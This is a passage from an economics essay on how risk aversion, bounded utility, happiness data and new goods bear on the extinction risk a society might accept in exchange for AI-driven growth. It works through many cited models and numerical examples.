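Pindyck and Wang instead estimate the permanent consumption tax people would accept if the revenue could limit the damage from shocks. People would accept a tax of 6.7 percent to ensure that no shock destroys more than 15 percent of the capital stock, 2.4 percent for a limit of 20 percent, and 0.8 percent for a limit of 25 percent. The tax drops so quickly because the largest losses are very rare in their model. If the model used Barro's history of disasters, protection against losses of 30 percent or more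 would be worth far more than the 0.2 percent they calculate.

Adding up such figures across different dangers gives the wrong answer. Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society should sometimes not avert a catastrophe even though averting it would pass a cost-benefit test on its own. Their slides for a later talk, *Death and Destruction* (2017), give the example of a society that faces five catastrophes, each worth averting alone, but should perhaps avert only three.

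Suppose that γ is 2, that preventing any one of the five disasters is worth 20 percent of consumption when the other four remain, and that preventing each costs 13 percent of consumption. Once society has prevented the first, the future looks richer and safer, so further protection adds less utility. By their method, preventing the second is worth 16.7 percent of remaining consumption, the third 14.3 percent, the fourth 12.5 percent and the fifth 11.1 percent. Society should stop after three, because preventing the fourth is worth less than it costs. Similarly, if a planner estimates the value of AI safety while ignoring pandemics and nuclear war, the estimate is right only for a world that does nothing about those other risks.

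All these calculations concern lost consumption. In their 2020 paper, Martin and Pindyck add catastrophes that kill people and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They value a life at seven times lifetime consumption, close to Jones's ratio of 6. At γ = 2, an event that kills 5 percent of the population is then as bad as a 26 percent cut in everyone's consumption, and one that kills 10 percent is as bad as a 41 percent cut. At γ = 4, the equivalent cuts are 21 and 31 percent. A higher γ makes a given cut in consumption worse but doesn't change the value of a life, so a smaller cut matches the same number of deaths.

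Their pandemic example assumes γ = 3 and a 2 percent yearly chance of a pandemic that kills about 4 percent of people, roughly the death rate of the 1918 influenza in the United States. Under these assumptions, society should be willing to give up around 10 percent of consumption permanently to eliminate the risk. About a third of that comes from the background risk of economic disasters. Cutting the value of a statistical life from seven to three times lifetime consumption roughly halves the result, so the estimate depends on it at least as much as on γ.

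Under their formula at γ = 2, an event that kills everyone is as bad as everyone surviving on one eighth of today's consumption. That is close to the level at which Jones's utility function reaches zero, one seventh of today's consumption.

### Why investors cannot price extinction

Two investors who both expect a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year would trade at identical prices even if one thought death only slightly worse than life today and the other thought it immeasurably worse. Shares and bills would both be useless after extinction, so each investor treats every future payment as 1 percent less likely to reach them for each year they wait. Both therefore want about one percentage point more return on shares and on bills, which leaves the equity premium unchanged. The utility of being dead does not affect prices because no purchase or sale changes it.

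A catastrophe that leaves survivors can greatly raise the equity premium, even if it is very unlikely. Suppose there were one chance in 100,000 each year that people would survive on a twentieth of today's consumption, with shares falling in proportion and bills keeping their value. At γ = 3, an extra dollar would be worth 8,000 times as much to them as it is today, and this possibility alone would produce a premium of 7.6 percent. If the same event killed everyone, it would have no effect on the premium, so a high premium could reflect fear of near-extinction but not of extinction itself.

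### What interest rates say about AI

Although extinction leaves the premium unchanged, it raises interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in 2023 that the prospect of transformative AI should make real interest rates high whether people expect it to enrich them or to kill them. People who expect riches have less reason to save for a future in which they will have plenty, and people who expect to die have less reason to save for a future they won't see. Borrowers must then offer more to attract lenders. With a yearly risk of extinction added to the formula that Ramsey published, the real interest rate is roughly

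impatience + extinction risk + γ × growth rate.

If investors were certain that growth would rise from 2 to 10 percent, the real interest rate would rise by 8 percentage points at γ = 1 and by 24 at γ = 3. A 1 percent yearly risk of extinction would add only one point at any γ. Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates at 30- to 50-year horizons were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

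The effect on long-term rates is much smaller if investors are unsure. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance that in 30 years AI will have made them ten times as rich as they would otherwise be. A dollar in that future is worth a tenth of its usual value at γ = 1 and a thousandth at γ = 3. The price of a bond that pays out once, in 30 years, falls by 18 percent at γ = 1 and 20 percent at γ = 3, but its annual yield rises by only 0.66 to 0.75 percentage points. If the 20 percent is a chance of extinction instead, the yield rises by 0.75 points. Even in a perfectly efficient bond market, yields would therefore barely differ between log utility (γ = 1) and γ = 3, or between enormous wealth and human extinction, because an extra dollar is nearly worthless in both futures.

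Even the direction of the effect is disputed. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If growth brings goods that nobody can buy today, people may want to save for them, and a dollar in a richer future may be worth more to them than the formula assumes.

The New York University economist Caleb Maresca has built models that make opposite predictions about interest rates. In the first, Maresca (2025) finds that expectations of transformative AI could raise rates well before any breakthrough. Households in that model also value wealth for the strategic advantage it will bring, and accept lower returns on productive capital for that advantage. His newer model, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), allows for differences between investors. In its main calibration,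 growth rises from 2 to 11 percent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the equity premium grows from 6 percent to over 20 percent. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, so under this model low long-term rates would not be evidence against transformative AI.

Share prices are just as hard to interpret. Andrew Chen, in work on hedging an AI singularity, suggests that AI shares may be expensive because they would pay off if AI made most investors worse off. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that AI halves the typical investor's consumption and doubles the price of AI shares. Under the pricing rule for disasters, an investor with γ = 3 would hold the shares even if they returned 7 percentage points less than bills on average. At γ = 1, the gap would be one point. High prices could therefore reflect fear as well as optimism, but only fear of outcomes in which shareholders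 survive and keep their shares.

### Using a γ from finance in the AI gamble

At face value, the estimates from finance imply that great caution is warranted. Raising γ from 3 to 4 lowers the tolerable risk from 7.6 to 5.3 percent for a tenfold rise in consumption, and from 1.9 to 1.0 percent in Jones's model with 10 percent growth. Share prices are evidence about α, but separating α from γ leaves the tolerable risk about as low.

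These figures depend on a part of the utility curve about which disasters provide little evidence. Barro's events reduced output to between 36 and 85 percent of its earlier level, so they show how steep utility is below today's consumption, while the gains from the AI gamble lie above it. Good surprises barely affect the premium. At γ = 3, a 1.7 percent yearly chance that consumption and share prices rise by half adds about 0.6 points, a tenth of what an equally likely fall by half adds. A planner whose γ was 3 below today's consumption and 1 above it would demand the same compensation for disasters as one whose γ was 3 everywhere. But the first planner would accept a 27.7 percent risk of extinction for a tenfold rise in consumption, because the gain would be the same as under log utility.

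The long history of the equity premium is some evidence against such a sharp change in γ. American consumption per person rose more than tenfold between 1880 and 2004. If γ had fallen steeply as people grew richer, investors should have demanded a smaller premium to hold shares. Instead, the premium was 7.6 percentage points from the mid-twentieth century to the early 2000s, compared with 6.6 over the whole period. This argument works only if the danger of disaster stayed about the same, but investors after 1950 also had to worry about nuclear war.

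A γ from finance is most useful for AI risks that people would survive. If the bad outcome were a permanent halving of everyone's consumption, a planner with γ = 3 would accept up to a 25 percent chance of it in exchange for a tenfold rise in consumption otherwise, and a planner with log utility would accept up to 77 percent. Share prices are direct evidence of how bad that halving would be. When the bad outcome is extinction, its badness has to be estimated from the value of life, and a γ of 3 or 4 provides only a guess at how little the extra wealth would add to welfare.

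## Utility functions whose curvature changes with wealth

Economists assume a constant γ mostly for convenience, because it shortens the algebra and lets them apply an estimate from ordinary incomes to every other income. But *Bounding risk aversion* points out that there is generally no reason to expect people to have the same relative risk aversion at every income. If γ varies with income, there is no single value to estimate.

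This matters for the AI gamble because whether utility has a ceiling depends on γ at levels of consumption nobody has experienced, while the estimates of γ come mostly from incomes close to today's average.

### Curves that agree today and diverge later

Suppose two planners both have a γ of exactly 1 today, consume 1 and value a year of life at six years of consumption. The first has log utility. The second has exponential utility, with marginal utility

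u′(c) = e^(−(c−1)).

The second planner's γ equals consumption, c, so it is 1 today and rises to 10 if consumption grows tenfold. Raising consumption from 1 to X adds 1 − e^(−(X−1)) to utility, so no increase can add more than 1. In exchange for infinite consumption, this planner accepts an extinction risk of at most 1/7, or 14.3 percent, while the planner with log utility accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

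Two other planners have a γ of 2 today. One has CRRA utility. The other's utility is proportional to log(c − 0.5), as if the first half of today's consumption did no more than keep people alive. If marginal utility today is 1, this planner has

u′(c) = 0.5 / (c − 0.5) and γ = c / (c − 0.5).

Here γ falls from 2 today to 1.05 after consumption rises tenfold. The utility gain when consumption rises to X times today's level is 0.5 · log(2X − 1). This gain grows without limit as X increases, so this planner would accept any risk for infinite consumption, whereas the CRRA planner would accept a risk of up to 14.3 percent.

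| Utility | γ today | γ after a tenfold rise | Tolerable risk, consumption doubles | Tenfold rise | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 | 10.4% | 27.7% | 100% |
| Exponential | 1 | 10 | 9.5% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| CRRA, γ = 2 | 2 | 2 | 7.7% | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| log(c − 0.5) | 2 | 1.05 | 8.4% | 19.7% | 100% |

Planners with the same γ today accept nearly the same risk when consumption doubles, but we cannot infer from today's γ how much risk they accept when consumption becomes infinite.

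The function log(c − 0.5) also has a γ above 1 at every level of consumption but no ceiling, because γ approaches 1. Utility is sure to have a ceiling only if γ eventually stays above 1 by some fixed margin. If γ eventually stays at 1 or below, there is no ceiling.

Data from high incomes could distinguish between the curves in the table. The 95th percentile of American households is at roughly 3.5 times the median, and at 3.5 times today's consumption, exponential utility has a γ of 3.5 while log utility has a γ of 1. But no data on ordinary people could distinguish log utility from a curve whose γ is 1 up to a hundred times today's consumption and 2 beyond that. Unlike log utility, this curve has a ceiling, and its tolerable risk for infinite consumption is 48 percent.

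Even at incomes people already have, some choices reveal little about curvature. *Non-Diversified Portfolios with Subjective Expected Utility* (2023) shows this for investors who do not diversify. If a finite set of their choices is consistent with risk aversion and a particular set of beliefs about the odds, it is also consistent with risk neutrality and with risk seeking under the same beliefs.

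### The main families

Many of the alternatives to CRRA belong to a class that economists call HARA, for hyperbolic absolute risk aversion. In this class, −u′/u″ is a straight line in consumption, A + B·c, which makes

γ = c / (A + B·c).

Setting A to zero gives CRRA utility, and setting B to zero gives exponential utility. As people get richer, γ falls if A is negative and rises if A is positive. Setting B to −1 gives quadratic utility, which peaks when consumption reaches A and then declines. A planner with quadratic utility and a γ of 1 today would want no more consumption once it had doubled, and would accept a risk of at most 7.7 percent, however large the gain.

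In the table, a, b, h, m and s are positive constants that differ from family to family, and γ₀ is the value of γ at zero consumption.

| Family | γ at consumption c | As consumption rises, γ | Ceiling on utility | Utility near zero consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | a·c | rises without limit | yes | finite |
| Subsistence (Stone–Geary) | h·c / (c − s) | falls towards h | only if h is above 1 | undefined below s |
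| Pareto | h·c / (c + s), h above 1 | rises from 0 towards h | yes | finite |
| Expo-power | 1 − a + a·b·c^a | rises from 1 − a without limit | yes | finite |
| Linear fractional | (γ₀·m + h·c) / (m + c) | moves from γ₀ towards h | only if h is above 1 | finite if γ₀ is below 1 |

Exponential utility implies that people would pay the same amount to avoid a given gamble however rich they are. Someone who lives on $4 million a year would pay as much to avoid a $10,000 coin toss as someone who lives on $40,000. Levy calls this behaviour very unrealistic, so exponential utility is a poor reason to believe in a low ceiling on utility.

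Stone–Geary utility counts only consumption above a subsistence level s. If γ is 2 today, the tolerable risk for infinite consumption is 14.3 percent when s is zero, 20 percent when s is a quarter of today's consumption, and 100 percent when s is half. But half of American consumption is about $20,000 a year, which is too high for a subsistence level because much of the world lives on less. With a more realistic level of $1,000 a year, the tolerable risk is 14.6 percent, so subsistence needs alone give little reason to expect γ to fall much from today's level. Levy's limits of 0.75 and 1.15 apply to h in this family, because he can restate his gambles in dollars above subsistence.

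Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2013), in *Pareto utility*, looked for a function that would work with any probability distribution, including those in which catastrophes are relatively common. Their choice was

u(c) = 1 − (1 + c/s)^(1−h),

which has a floor as well as a ceiling, so no gamble can have infinite expected utility in either direction. As people get richer, they become less averse to a gamble of a fixed size in dollars but more averse to one that is a fixed percentage of their consumption. With h = 2 and s = 1, γ is 1 today and approaches 2. The tolerable risk is then 21 percent for a tenfold rise and 25 percent for infinite consumption.

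Expo-power utility, u(c) = −e^(−b·c^a), combines a power function with an exponential one. With a = 0.5 and b = 1, γ is also 1 today but grows without limit, though much more slowly than under exponential utility. It reaches 2.1 after a tenfold rise in consumption and 5.5 after a hundredfold rise. The tolerable risks are 23 percent for the tenfold rise and 25 percent for the hundredfold rise, almost the same as in the Pareto example, because most of the possible gain in utility comes before the two curves separate.

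The linear fractional form is the most flexible of the five. *Linear fractional relative risk aversion* (Behrens and Murata, 2026) shows that it closely approximates almost any smooth pattern of curvature near a chosen point, so a researcher can use data to estimate whether γ rises or falls. If γ₀ is 0.5, h is 2 and γ is 1 today, the tolerable risk is 22 percent for a tenfold rise in consumption and 27 percent for infinite consumption. But the ceiling depends on h, the value of γ at infinity, and a good fit near one point is weak evidence about h.

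Behrens and Murata estimated the form from the markups and sales of firms in eleven sectors. In their model, a firm's markup as a share of its price equals the γ of buyers' utility from its product. They found that γ rises with quantity in four sectors, falls in four and is constant in three. The pooled data fit a rising γ. These results concern how quickly extra units of a single product lose value to buyers. Someone can have all the soap they want and still value other consumption, so a rising γ for single products does not imply a rising γ for total consumption.

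Functions with a floor assign too high a utility to extreme poverty. In the exponential, Pareto, expo-power and linear fractional examples, a year of life with no consumption has a utility between 2.6 and 4.3, compared with 6 today. Nobody can survive without consuming anything, so a value of zero or less would make more sense. CRRA with γ = 2 has the opposite problem, because it assigns many poor people's lives a lower utility than death.

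### Arrow's argument for rising curvature

In 1965 the economist Kenneth Arrow proposed that γ rises with wealth. He reasoned that utility should have both an upper and a lower bound, which requires γ to be below 1 at very low consumption and above 1 at very high consumption.

Arrow and Priebsch (2014), in *Bliss, Catastrophe, and Rational Policy*, explain why utility might need a ceiling. Without one, some gambles have infinite expected utility, as the St. Petersburg game does when its prizes grow fast enough. Suppose a planner could have a one-in-a-trillion chance of playing such a game, with extinction otherwise. The expected utility would still be infinite, however small the chance, so the planner would prefer this to life as it is today. That violates one of the axioms from which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived expected utility theory, which implies that if extinction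 is worse than life today, then extinction with a small enough chance of something better is also worse. A planner who accepts the axioms must therefore either exclude such gambles or put a ceiling on utility. Gambles with infinitely negative expected utility create the same problem in reverse, so the planner must either exclude them too or put a floor under utility.

Utility can have a floor only if γ drops below 1 at very low consumption. Otherwise, each halving of consumption near zero would take away at least as much utility as the one before, and utility would fall without limit. No CRRA function has both a ceiling and a floor, and log utility has neither. Suen (2009), in *Bounding the CRRA Utility Functions*, derives conditions for boundedness and uses them to construct a bounded version of CRRA utility.

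Arrow's argument implies that γ must cross 1 at some level of consumption, but it doesn't establish which level. Suppose γ is 0.5 below the crossing point and 2 above it. If the crossing point is at or below today's consumption, the tolerable risk for infinite consumption is 14 percent. If it is at ten times today's consumption, the tolerable risk is 56 percent, and at a hundred times it is 82 percent. According to Levy, Arrow argued for a γ of about 1.

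Not everyone accepts that utility needs a ceiling. Karl Menger, who studied faster-growing prizes in 1934, considered bounded utility but thought it more likely that people underestimate small probabilities. Lloyd Shapley argues in *Lotteries and Menus* (1976) that the game has little to do with whether utility is bounded, because unbounded utility causes similar trouble without any lottery. For example, someone who could name any finite sum and receive it would have no best choice, since a larger sum would always be better.

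The axioms can also be revised. Leonard Savage, whose version of expected utility theory allows for people's own beliefs about the odds, wrote in 1954 that bounded utility was reasonable but mathematically awkward. He seems not to have noticed until later that his axioms required it. *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics"* (1993) adapts his framework to allow unbounded utility. A planner who adopts such a version, or who believes that no real gamble has an infinite expected payoff, can keep log utility without contradiction.

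### Do richer people take smaller risks?

Arrow also expected richer people to put more dollars into risky assets but a smaller share of their wealth, as HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* explains. In simple investment models, that share is inversely proportional to γ. If γ doubled between a wealth of $100,000 and $1 million, the share would halve. Under CRRA it would stay the same, and if γ fell with wealth, it would rise.

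Levy lists several studies that support a constant γ, including Friend and Blume (1975) on American investors, Brunnermeier and Nagel (2008) on how households adjust their investments when their wealth changes, and Chiappori and Paiella's *Relative Risk Aversion Is Constant* (2011), which uses panel data. Panel data matter here because they follow the same people over time. Some people are rich because they took risks that paid off, so comparing rich and poor people at a single moment can make γ seem to fall with wealth even if nobody's γ ever changes.

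These studies are good evidence against exponential utility, under which someone with $50,000 in shares would still hold $50,000 in shares after becoming a hundred times as rich. They are weaker evidence against a gentle rise or fall in γ. The fraction of their wealth that people invest in shares also depends on fees, taxes and what they know about shares, and researchers must decide whether to count a house as a safe or a risky asset. Household surveys also include few very rich people.

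### Happiness at high incomes

Surveys of wellbeing offer a more direct test for satiation. If people's answers rise in proportion to their utility, then plotting those answers against the logarithm of income gives a straight line when γ is 1, a line that gets steeper when γ is below 1, and a line that goes flat when extra income no longer adds utility. Many researchers used to claim that the line went flat somewhere between $8,000 and $25,000 a year.

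Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, found no such point. They used a Gallup poll of 155 countries that asks people to rate their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Among countries with a GDP per person below $15,000, doubling GDP went with a rise of 0.17 standard deviations in ladder scores. Among richer countries, the rise was 0.47. Within countries, doubling household income went with a larger rise above $15,000 than below it in 61 of the 98 countries tested. Taken literally, a larger rise per doubling among the rich implies a γ below 1, although rich countries also have better health care and government, which could raise satisfaction regardless of what people consume.

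In a 2007 American poll, 35 percent of people with household incomes below $10,000 called themselves very happy, compared with 60 percent at $100,000 to $150,000 and 83 percent at $250,000 to $500,000. Everyone above $500,000 called themselves very happy, but there were only eight of them.

Income may affect daily emotions differently from overall judgements of life. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' emotional wellbeing stopped improving at an income of about $75,000. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, asked working Americans on their phones how they felt at that moment. Across more than a million answers, wellbeing rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

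The two sides then analysed the phone data together in *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023). They confirmed the straight line for average happiness but found that the pattern differed between people. Among the least happy 15 to 20 percent, happiness rose with income up to $100,000 and then hardly at all. Among the happiest 30 percent, it rose faster above $100,000 than below. They suggest that the earlier study missed this because its yes-or-no questions could identify unhappy people but not distinguish happy people from very happy ones.

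Even the flattening among unhappy people is uncertain. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that the joint analysis took the $100,000 threshold from the older study rather than estimating it. When he estimated the shape from the data, a curve did not fit clearly better than a straight line, and any flattening seemed to begin only above $200,000, where there are few observations. He adds that the surveys measure income before tax. If high earners pay a larger share in tax, their spending rises more slowly than their income, so happiness could flatten against income without flattening against consumption.

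*Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites other studies, based on the American Time Use Survey and a German household panel, that find no link between income and daily happiness. Survey results therefore agree more about how people judge their lives than about how they feel from day to day, and a planner has to decide which of the two is closer to utility.

The size of income's effect on happiness matters as well as the shape of the curve. In the phone data, median happiness was only about five points higher, on a 100-point scale, at a household income of $250,000 than at $15,000. At that rate, a tenfold rise in income would add about four points. To raise someone's score from 60 to 64, a planner who treats death as a score of zero would accept an extinction risk of 6 percent. If a score of 50 were no better than death, the planner would accept 29 percent. The curve is logarithmic in both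 cases, so the difference comes entirely from the score at which life stops being worth living.

### Where the data run out

In Nautilus' *Does More Money Make Us Happier?* (2023), Killingsworth describes his data as good up to incomes of about $500,000 a year. Beyond that, researchers depend on small or unusual samples. *The Amount and Source of Millionaires' Wealth (Moderately) Predict Their Happiness* (Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 4,000 millionaires in 17 countries. In its first survey, people worth $3 million to $8 million were no more satisfied than those worth $1.5 million to $3 million, and people worth more than $8 million were only slightly more satisfied. All the group averages were between 5.79 and 5.97 on a seven-point scale.

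Killingsworth later compared existing surveys of millionaires and of the Forbes 400, the richest Americans, with his own sample of 33,000 working adults. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, average life satisfaction was just above 4 out of 7 for people with low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthiest groups. The gap in satisfaction between the wealthy and people who earned $70,000 to $80,000 was nearly three times the gap between that middle group and the poor.

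This gap looks too large for log utility. Under log utility, if the poor live on $15,000 a year and middle earners on $75,000, the wealthy would need more than $9 million a year to be that much more satisfied. The median income in both of Donnelly and colleagues' surveys was only $100,000 to $150,000. Either γ is well below 1 at high incomes, or the millionaires differ from the other participants in ways that have little to do with consumption. The nearly flat results among the millionaires point to the second explanation. Killingsworth also warns that his comparison does not show that money causes the difference, and part of it may come from being richer than other people.

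Lottery wins could in principle isolate the effect of money, but Donnelly and colleagues found that earlier studies included few big winners. One study compared 22 people who had won an average of $480,000 with their neighbours and found the winners no happier. Another followed 137 people who had won about $200,000 on average and found a small improvement after two years. Neither sample is large enough to measure γ.

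An income of $500,000 is about 6.4 times the 2021 American median, so the better data cover much of a tenfold rise. Suppose log utility holds up to that point and income stands in for consumption. The tolerable risk for a tenfold rise would then be 24 percent if consumption beyond $500,000 added no utility, and 29 percent if marginal utility stopped falling there. Any curve on which marginal utility keeps falling without becoming negative gives an answer between those two figures. For infinite consumption, the tolerable risk would be 24 percent if people were satiated at $500,000, 28 percent if γ rose to 3 there, 66 percent if it rose only to 1.1, and 100 percent if it stayed at 1.

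## New goods, better lives and more people as ways past the ceiling

All the utility functions so far treat consumption as a single quantity, as if growth brought only more of what people already buy. Growth also brings new kinds of goods, such as medicines that cure infections, which no number of horses and carriages could do. If the ceiling on utility only limits what today's goods can do for people, AI could raise it by inventing new ones. AI might also make people happier at any level of consumption, or allow more people to live. At γ = 2, each of these benefits could justify far more risk than extra consumption does, if society had no safer way to get it.

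### A ceiling for each good

In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, the economist Philip Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that utility rises with consumption towards an upper limit. Yet a middle-class American today seems better off than someone with any number of horses and nothing else. Trammell keeps status out of this comparison by multiplying everyone's horses by the same factor, so that nobody's rank changes. It would be odd to say that the American is better off because she consumes more than an infinite amount, so Trammell concludes that no single measure of consumption can rank societies that have very different goods.

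Nathan Rothschild was the richest person in the world in the 1830s, with a fortune equal to about 0.6 percent of British national income. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, from Faster, Please!, recounts that he died in 1836 of an infection that $10 worth of antibiotics could probably cure today.

Trammell's alternative is to add up utility over a range of N goods, each of which satiates. If all goods cost the same, people spread their consumption C evenly and consume C/N of each. With γ = 2 for each good, and today's N and C both set to 1, the utility function from the earlier tables becomes

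U = N · (7 − N/C) = 7N − N²/C.

Utility today is still 6. Its upper limit is 7N for a fixed range of goods, and this limit rises in proportion as the range widens. The table gives the tolerable risk in the one-off gamble.

| Range of goods (today = 1) | Ceiling | Consumption unchanged | Tenfold rise | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0% | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| 1.1 | 7.7 | 7.6% | 20.8% | 22.1% |
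| 1.5 | 10.5 | 27.3% | 41.6% | 42.9% |
| 2 | 14 | 40.0% | 55.9% | 57.1% |

Doubling the range of goods raises the ceiling on utility from 7 to 14, and the risk worth accepting to reach it from 14 to 57 percent. Much of the benefit requires no extra consumption, since spreading today's budget over twice as many goods raises utility from 6 to 10. Widening the range by only 10 percent raises utility about as much as doubling consumption with the old goods.

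If the range of goods grows as fast as consumption, people consume the same amount of each good as before, and utility rises in proportion to total consumption. A planner would then accept a 90 percent risk of extinction for a tenfold rise in both, more than three times the risk that log utility allows. Jones's planner would never switch off an AI that brings 10 percent growth and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, because each year's growth would add 10 percent to utility, against an expected loss of only 1 percent.

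Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that richer societies will spend more on preventing extinction because further consumption is worth so little to them. New products could weaken this effect by giving them something else to buy. Trammell concludes that people who care most about the distant future might therefore want to slow the arrival of new products for a while, even though those products drive most of the long-run rise in welfare in his model.

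These results depend on new goods being poor substitutes for old ones. Growth models since Paul Romer's in 1990 have usually assumed the opposite. In one version, someone who loses access to half of all products can make up for it by consuming twice as much in total. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, still combine log utility with products that substitute easily for each other. When products are such easy substitutes, a wider range of goods works like extra consumption, and if γ is above 1 the ceiling stays where it was. Trammell accepts that many new products are easy substitutes for old ones. A loaf of bread twice the usual size doesn't benefit anyone who could have bought two ordinary loaves, so N should count only goods different enough to provide a benefit that more of the old goods could not.

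The formula also assumes that new goods are worth as much as existing ones, which include food, shelter and antibiotics. Later goods may well add less, since people have time for only so many films and concerts in a day. If the first unit of range added 7 and each further unit added half as much as the one before, the ceiling would never exceed 14, however many goods people invented. If the second unit instead added a half as much as the first, the third a third as much as the first, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the ceiling could rise without limit. Anyone estimating the ceiling must then guess the value of goods that nobody has invented, much as they had to guess γ at unobserved levels of consumption.

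### How much quality and novelty the statistics miss

Statisticians already try to adjust official figures for real consumption to account for better products, but they probably miss much of the improvement. When a shop replaces an old model with a better, more expensive one, they have to decide how much of the higher price is inflation and how much is quality.

Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, avoided this problem by studying lighting, where the service, illumination, has not changed since Babylonian times. He found that traditional price indexes had understated the growth in light output since about 1800 by a factor of 900 to 1,600.

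Most products have improved less than lighting. *Quantifying Quality Growth* (Bils and Klenow, 2001) studied 66 durable goods between 1980 and 1996, gauging each good's range of quality by the gap between what richer and poorer households pay for it. It estimated that quality rose by 3.7 percent a year, of which 2.2 points showed up as inflation. Bils (2009) later concluded that official inflation for consumer durables was almost 2 points a year too high.

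Statistical agencies make a different error when products disappear. They often assume that the prices of these products would have moved like those of the products that survived, although products usually disappear because something better has replaced them. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2019) estimates that this error hid about half a percentage point of American growth a year between 1983 and 2013, mostly in hotels and restaurants.

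The largest recent correction comes from Verónica Bäcker-Peral and Benjamin Wittenbrink at MIT, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Cataloging Growth* (2026). They used language models to extract product features from 5.1 million Sears catalogue listings and estimated how prices depended on those features. By their index, American consumption of goods grew 39-fold between 1900 and 1990, compared with 10.3-fold in the standard figures. In one of their examples, cited in City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026), $5.98 bought a plaid gingham dress in 1922 and an ornate all-silk one in 1928.

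Corrections this large can't have applied throughout history. The gap between 39 and 10.3 is about 1.5 percentage points a year. Projecting that back four centuries would mean that someone with a conventionally measured income of $1,500 a year really lived on about $4. Gordon uses this kind of reasoning in *Apparel Prices 1914-93 and the Hulten/Brueghel Paradox* to suggest that the bias may have been zero or even negative for important products at some times. He also found from Sears catalogues that the quality-adjusted prices of women's dresses had risen very fast.

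Better price indexes would not solve Trammell's problem with the horses. Nordhaus proposed valuing a new kind of good by asking how much income people would need to be equally well off without it. *GDP-B* (Collis, Diewert and colleagues, 2025) uses choice experiments in a similar way to value Facebook and smartphone cameras. This approach works if some sum would compensate people for losing the good. There may be no such sum if the good raises the ceiling on utility, because even infinite spending on the old goods would leave people worse off.

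Real GDP can even grow more slowly because of an invention that makes everyone better off. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the example of an economy that produces only food, with output growing at 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, whose output grows at 1 percent. As people get their fill of food, they spend a growing share of their income on music, and GDP growth falls towards 1 percent. Without the quartets, GDP would eventually be higher by an arbitrarily large factor, but people would be worse off. A forecast that AI will raise measured consumption tenfold therefore leaves open how much better off people would be.

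### Which way the errors push γ

Official consumption figures that miss quality growth can make γ look too low. Suppose we knew how much utility Americans gained from goods between 1900 and 1990, and log utility (γ = 1) fit that gain, given the official 10.3-fold rise in consumption. If consumption really rose 39-fold, the same gain came from a much larger increase, so each extra unit must have added less. If marginal utility in 1900 is kept the same, the γ that fits rises to 1.27.

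Overstated inflation has a different effect on estimates that compare two growth rates. Costa and Kahn found that the value of a statistical life rose about 1.6 times as fast as income, so if income grew by 2 percent a year, that value would grow by 3.2 percent. If official inflation is one point too high, the true rates are 3 and 4.2 percent, and the ratio falls to 1.4. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the implied γ falls from about 1.4 to 1.2. The correction always moves the ratio towards 1, so it would raise ratios that are below 1. It doesn't affect estimates of how consumption growth changes with interest rates, as long as the error in measured inflation is the same every year.

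New kinds of goods also bias estimates of γ. With an interest rate of 3 percent, impatience of 1 percent and growth of 2 percent, Ramsey's formula gives a γ of 1. But if the range of goods also grows by 1 percent a year, consumption of each good grows by only 1 percent, and γ has to be 2 to explain the same interest rate. People are willing to save because there will be more things to spend the money on. Trammell adds, in an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), that this helps with the equity premium puzzle, since people can then dislike risk strongly and still save a lot.

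A planner who took γ = 1 from the saving data would nevertheless get the AI gamble wrong. In this example the range of goods grows as the square root of consumption, so the formula for utility becomes

U = 7√C − 1.

After a tenfold rise in consumption, utility is 21.1 and the tolerable risk is 72 percent. Log utility would give 8.3 and 28 percent, and γ = 2 with a fixed range of goods would give 6.9 and 13 percent. Savers in this economy behave exactly as if they had log utility, because saving depends only on what an extra dollar will buy in the future. They will enjoy the new goods whether or not they save, so we can't tell from their choices how much those goods improve life.

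### What past growth already includes

One reply is that growth has always brought new goods, so evidence from the past should already include their effect. Jess Riedel argues along these lines in a comment on *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (Trammell 2025). Riedel sees little reason to expect productivity gains from AI to differ from earlier ones in this respect, and so considers the past a reasonable guide. Trammell guesses that today's goods have a ceiling and that new goods have raised earlier ceilings many times.

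The reply works for some estimates of γ but not others. Surveys that compare the happiness of rich and poor people in the same year, and calculations from a single year's tax schedule, hold the range of goods fixed. Studies of how working hours or the value of a statistical life changed over decades include new goods, but only through their effect on the value of an extra dollar. The square-root example shows how much that can leave out.

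Trammell and Jones try to measure the whole gain. The value of a statistical life is the utility of a person's remaining life divided by the marginal utility of a dollar. Interest rates show how fast that marginal utility falls, since people who save must expect a later dollar, with interest, to be worth as much to them as a dollar now. Combining the two gives

growth in lifetime utility = growth in the VSL + impatience − interest rate.

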